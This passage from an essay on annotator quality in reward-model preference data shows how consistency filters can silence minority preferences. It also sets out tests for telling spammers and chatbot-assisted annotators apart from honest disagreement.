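Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as evidence that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness. At least part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is consistent and very strict, whether out of conviction or because they are clicking on the same spot. A consistency filter would keep that person, who might be the kind of spammer that stood out in DICES-350. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward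 model.

### How a consistent minority loses its vote

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators like short answers and 30 like detailed ones. In half the pairs, one response is clearly better and everyone prefers it. In the other half, the responses differ only in length. All 100 annotators work carefully and choose the response they prefer 90% of the time. An organiser takes the majority choice as correct and weights each annotator by how often they match it.

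| | Likes short answers | Likes detailed answers | Guesser, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the clearly better response | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Picks the shorter response when only length differs | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Matches the majority overall | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Log-odds weight | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the same choice when asked again | 82% | 82% | 50% |

The 30 people who like detail get the same weight as guessers. With 100 pairs each, most of them would score between 40% and 60%, so some would get small positive or negative weights by chance, and these would nearly cancel out. The last row shows that they are not guessing, and an organiser can measure it without knowing which pairs have a clearly better response.

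Removing them changes what a reward model learns. With equal weights, the shorter response gets 66% of the vote when only length differs, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.66 in the Bradley–Terry model. With the reliability weights, the share rises to 90% and the gap to 2.20, so the model would learn that nearly everyone wants short answers.

If length were the only difference in three quarters of the pairs, the minority would match the majority 30% of the time and get a weight of −0.85. Their votes for detailed answers would count as votes for short ones, and their correct choices on the other pairs would count as votes for the wrong answer.

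Removing the minority also makes the data look better. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on 68% of all pairs before the removal and 82% after it, even though none of the people removed were careless. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how people judge the duration of events, still used this kind of filtering. It repeatedly discarded the annotator with the lowest MACE score and measured agreement again, stopping at 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the discarded annotators may well have been careless, but the rise in agreement can't show that they were.

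### Where disagreement is still error

Some labels deserve less respect than others. An organiser can check whether a program passes its tests, whether a response keeps to 100 words, and whether a date is right. Someone who prefers a broken program has usually failed to notice that it is broken. Mistakes or malfunctions in a response contributed to 14% and 24% of the divided pairs in the two collections that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, so even genuine disagreements about preferences often involve something an organiser could check. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better, and recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight.

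Random clicks also don't reflect anyone's values, so keeping them in the data doesn't protect minorities. They only pull every result towards an even split, and how much harm this does depends on the question. If guessers supplied a tenth of the labels in the example above, the share choosing shorter responses would fall from 66% to 64%, whereas weighting the minority out raised it to 90%. On a pair of programs where attentive people choose the working one 99% of the time, the same proportion of guessers would lower the reward gap from 4.60 to 2.77.

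Guessers do the most damage on questions with right answers, where they are also easiest to catch. On questions of taste, a filter that mistakes minority opinions for spam can do far more damage than the spam. An organiser can filter guessers with less risk to minority opinions by asking separately whether a response is correct and which response the annotator prefers, then using agreement-based weights only for the correctness question.

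### A procedure for telling them apart

No single test separates spam from honest disagreement, but different annotators should produce different combinations of results.

| | Repeated pairs | Objective gold questions | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | Inconsistent on all of them | Fails | Low with everyone |
| Always picks the left | Inconsistent if the sides are swapped | Fails if the sides are shuffled | Low with everyone |
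| Submits a chatbot's choices | Consistent | Usually passes | Very high with users of the same chatbot |
| Honest, with a minority taste | Consistent | Passes | High with people who share the taste |
| Honest, but undecided | Inconsistent only on close pairs | Passes | Low on close pairs |

The organiser should keep every individual label, along with an annotator identifier, the time, and the side on which each response appeared. The public version of HelpSteer2 originally had only combined scores and left out samples with high disagreement, so outside researchers couldn't study the pairs that divided annotators until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual annotations. The organiser should also keep the labels of removed annotators and record the reason for each removal, because few datasets with known spammers survive. These records don't identify anyone as a spammer, and they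 make it easier to trace labels to people, so the organiser needs the annotators' consent and should store names separately.

The next step is to repeat some pairs for each person, as Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed, a few days later and with the sides swapped. About 15 repeats are enough to distinguish the careful people in the example, who repeat their choices 82% of the time, from guessers. The repeats should include some clear pairs, because an undecided person will be consistent on those and a guesser won't. The test misses people who follow a simple rule, use a chatbot or remember their earlier answers. It also misses people who consistently misunderstand the question, so it helps to ask a few annotators what they think "helpful" means.

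Gold questions are suitable only when the answer is objective. If the gold answer is the most popular preference, annotators fail for having a minority preference. Objective gold questions don't catch annotators who answer factual questions carefully and everything else carelessly. Chatbots can answer many of these gold questions, but some people who use chatbots still get them wrong. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though all the current chatbots Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They suspect that people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

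Records of timing and behaviour on the page can help identify spam that the choices alone don't show. Unusual speed is a common warning sign. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues about chatbot answers, 28 had noticed it. Checking speed catches people who click without reading, but Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were no faster than others. They took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, though the difference could be chance. Frequent switching between browser tabs was also an unreliable sign, because people switch for many reasons.

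Copying and pasting were the best signs in that survey, but a preference comparison takes only a click, so there is nothing to paste. An organiser can ask for a short written reason on a few pairs, then look for pasted text and for reasons that closely resemble one another. This won't catch someone who photographs the screen and retypes the chatbot's answer. Blocking paste is a poor alternative. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were irrelevant or uninformative, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

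Software that operates the browser itself leaves different traces. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three such agents attempt the survey. Gemini's always refused, Perplexity's pasted its answers, and Claude's filled in text without producing normal keyboard events. The agents admitted using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, while none of the people on Prolific admitted it. A direct question about AI use is easy to add and worth including, but a user could tell an agent to lie.

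The organiser can then look for stable groups by dividing the pairs at random into two halves, grouping people by their choices in the first half, and checking whether those groups also disagree in the second. Groups of guessers won't, but groups that differ in their taste for detail will. The test can miss a minority of three people, or a larger one whose members have each labelled only a few pairs. Chatbot users also form stable groups, but they agree more closely than people who share a taste. In the example, two people who submit the same chatbot's choices agree almost always, while two people who like detail agree 82% of the time. A group that has misread the instructions can look the same as a minority with a shared taste, and the organiser can only tell them apart by reading their written reasons or talking to them.

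An annotator who fails one test should be checked more closely, and removed only after failing tests of different kinds, such as choosing inconsistently on clear repeated pairs and also answering objective questions wrongly. The organiser should then train the model or count the votes both with and without the removed annotators' labels. If the results change mainly on questions of length, tone or politics, the filter has probably removed a point of view along with the spam, and those labels should be restored until someone has read the annotators' reasons.
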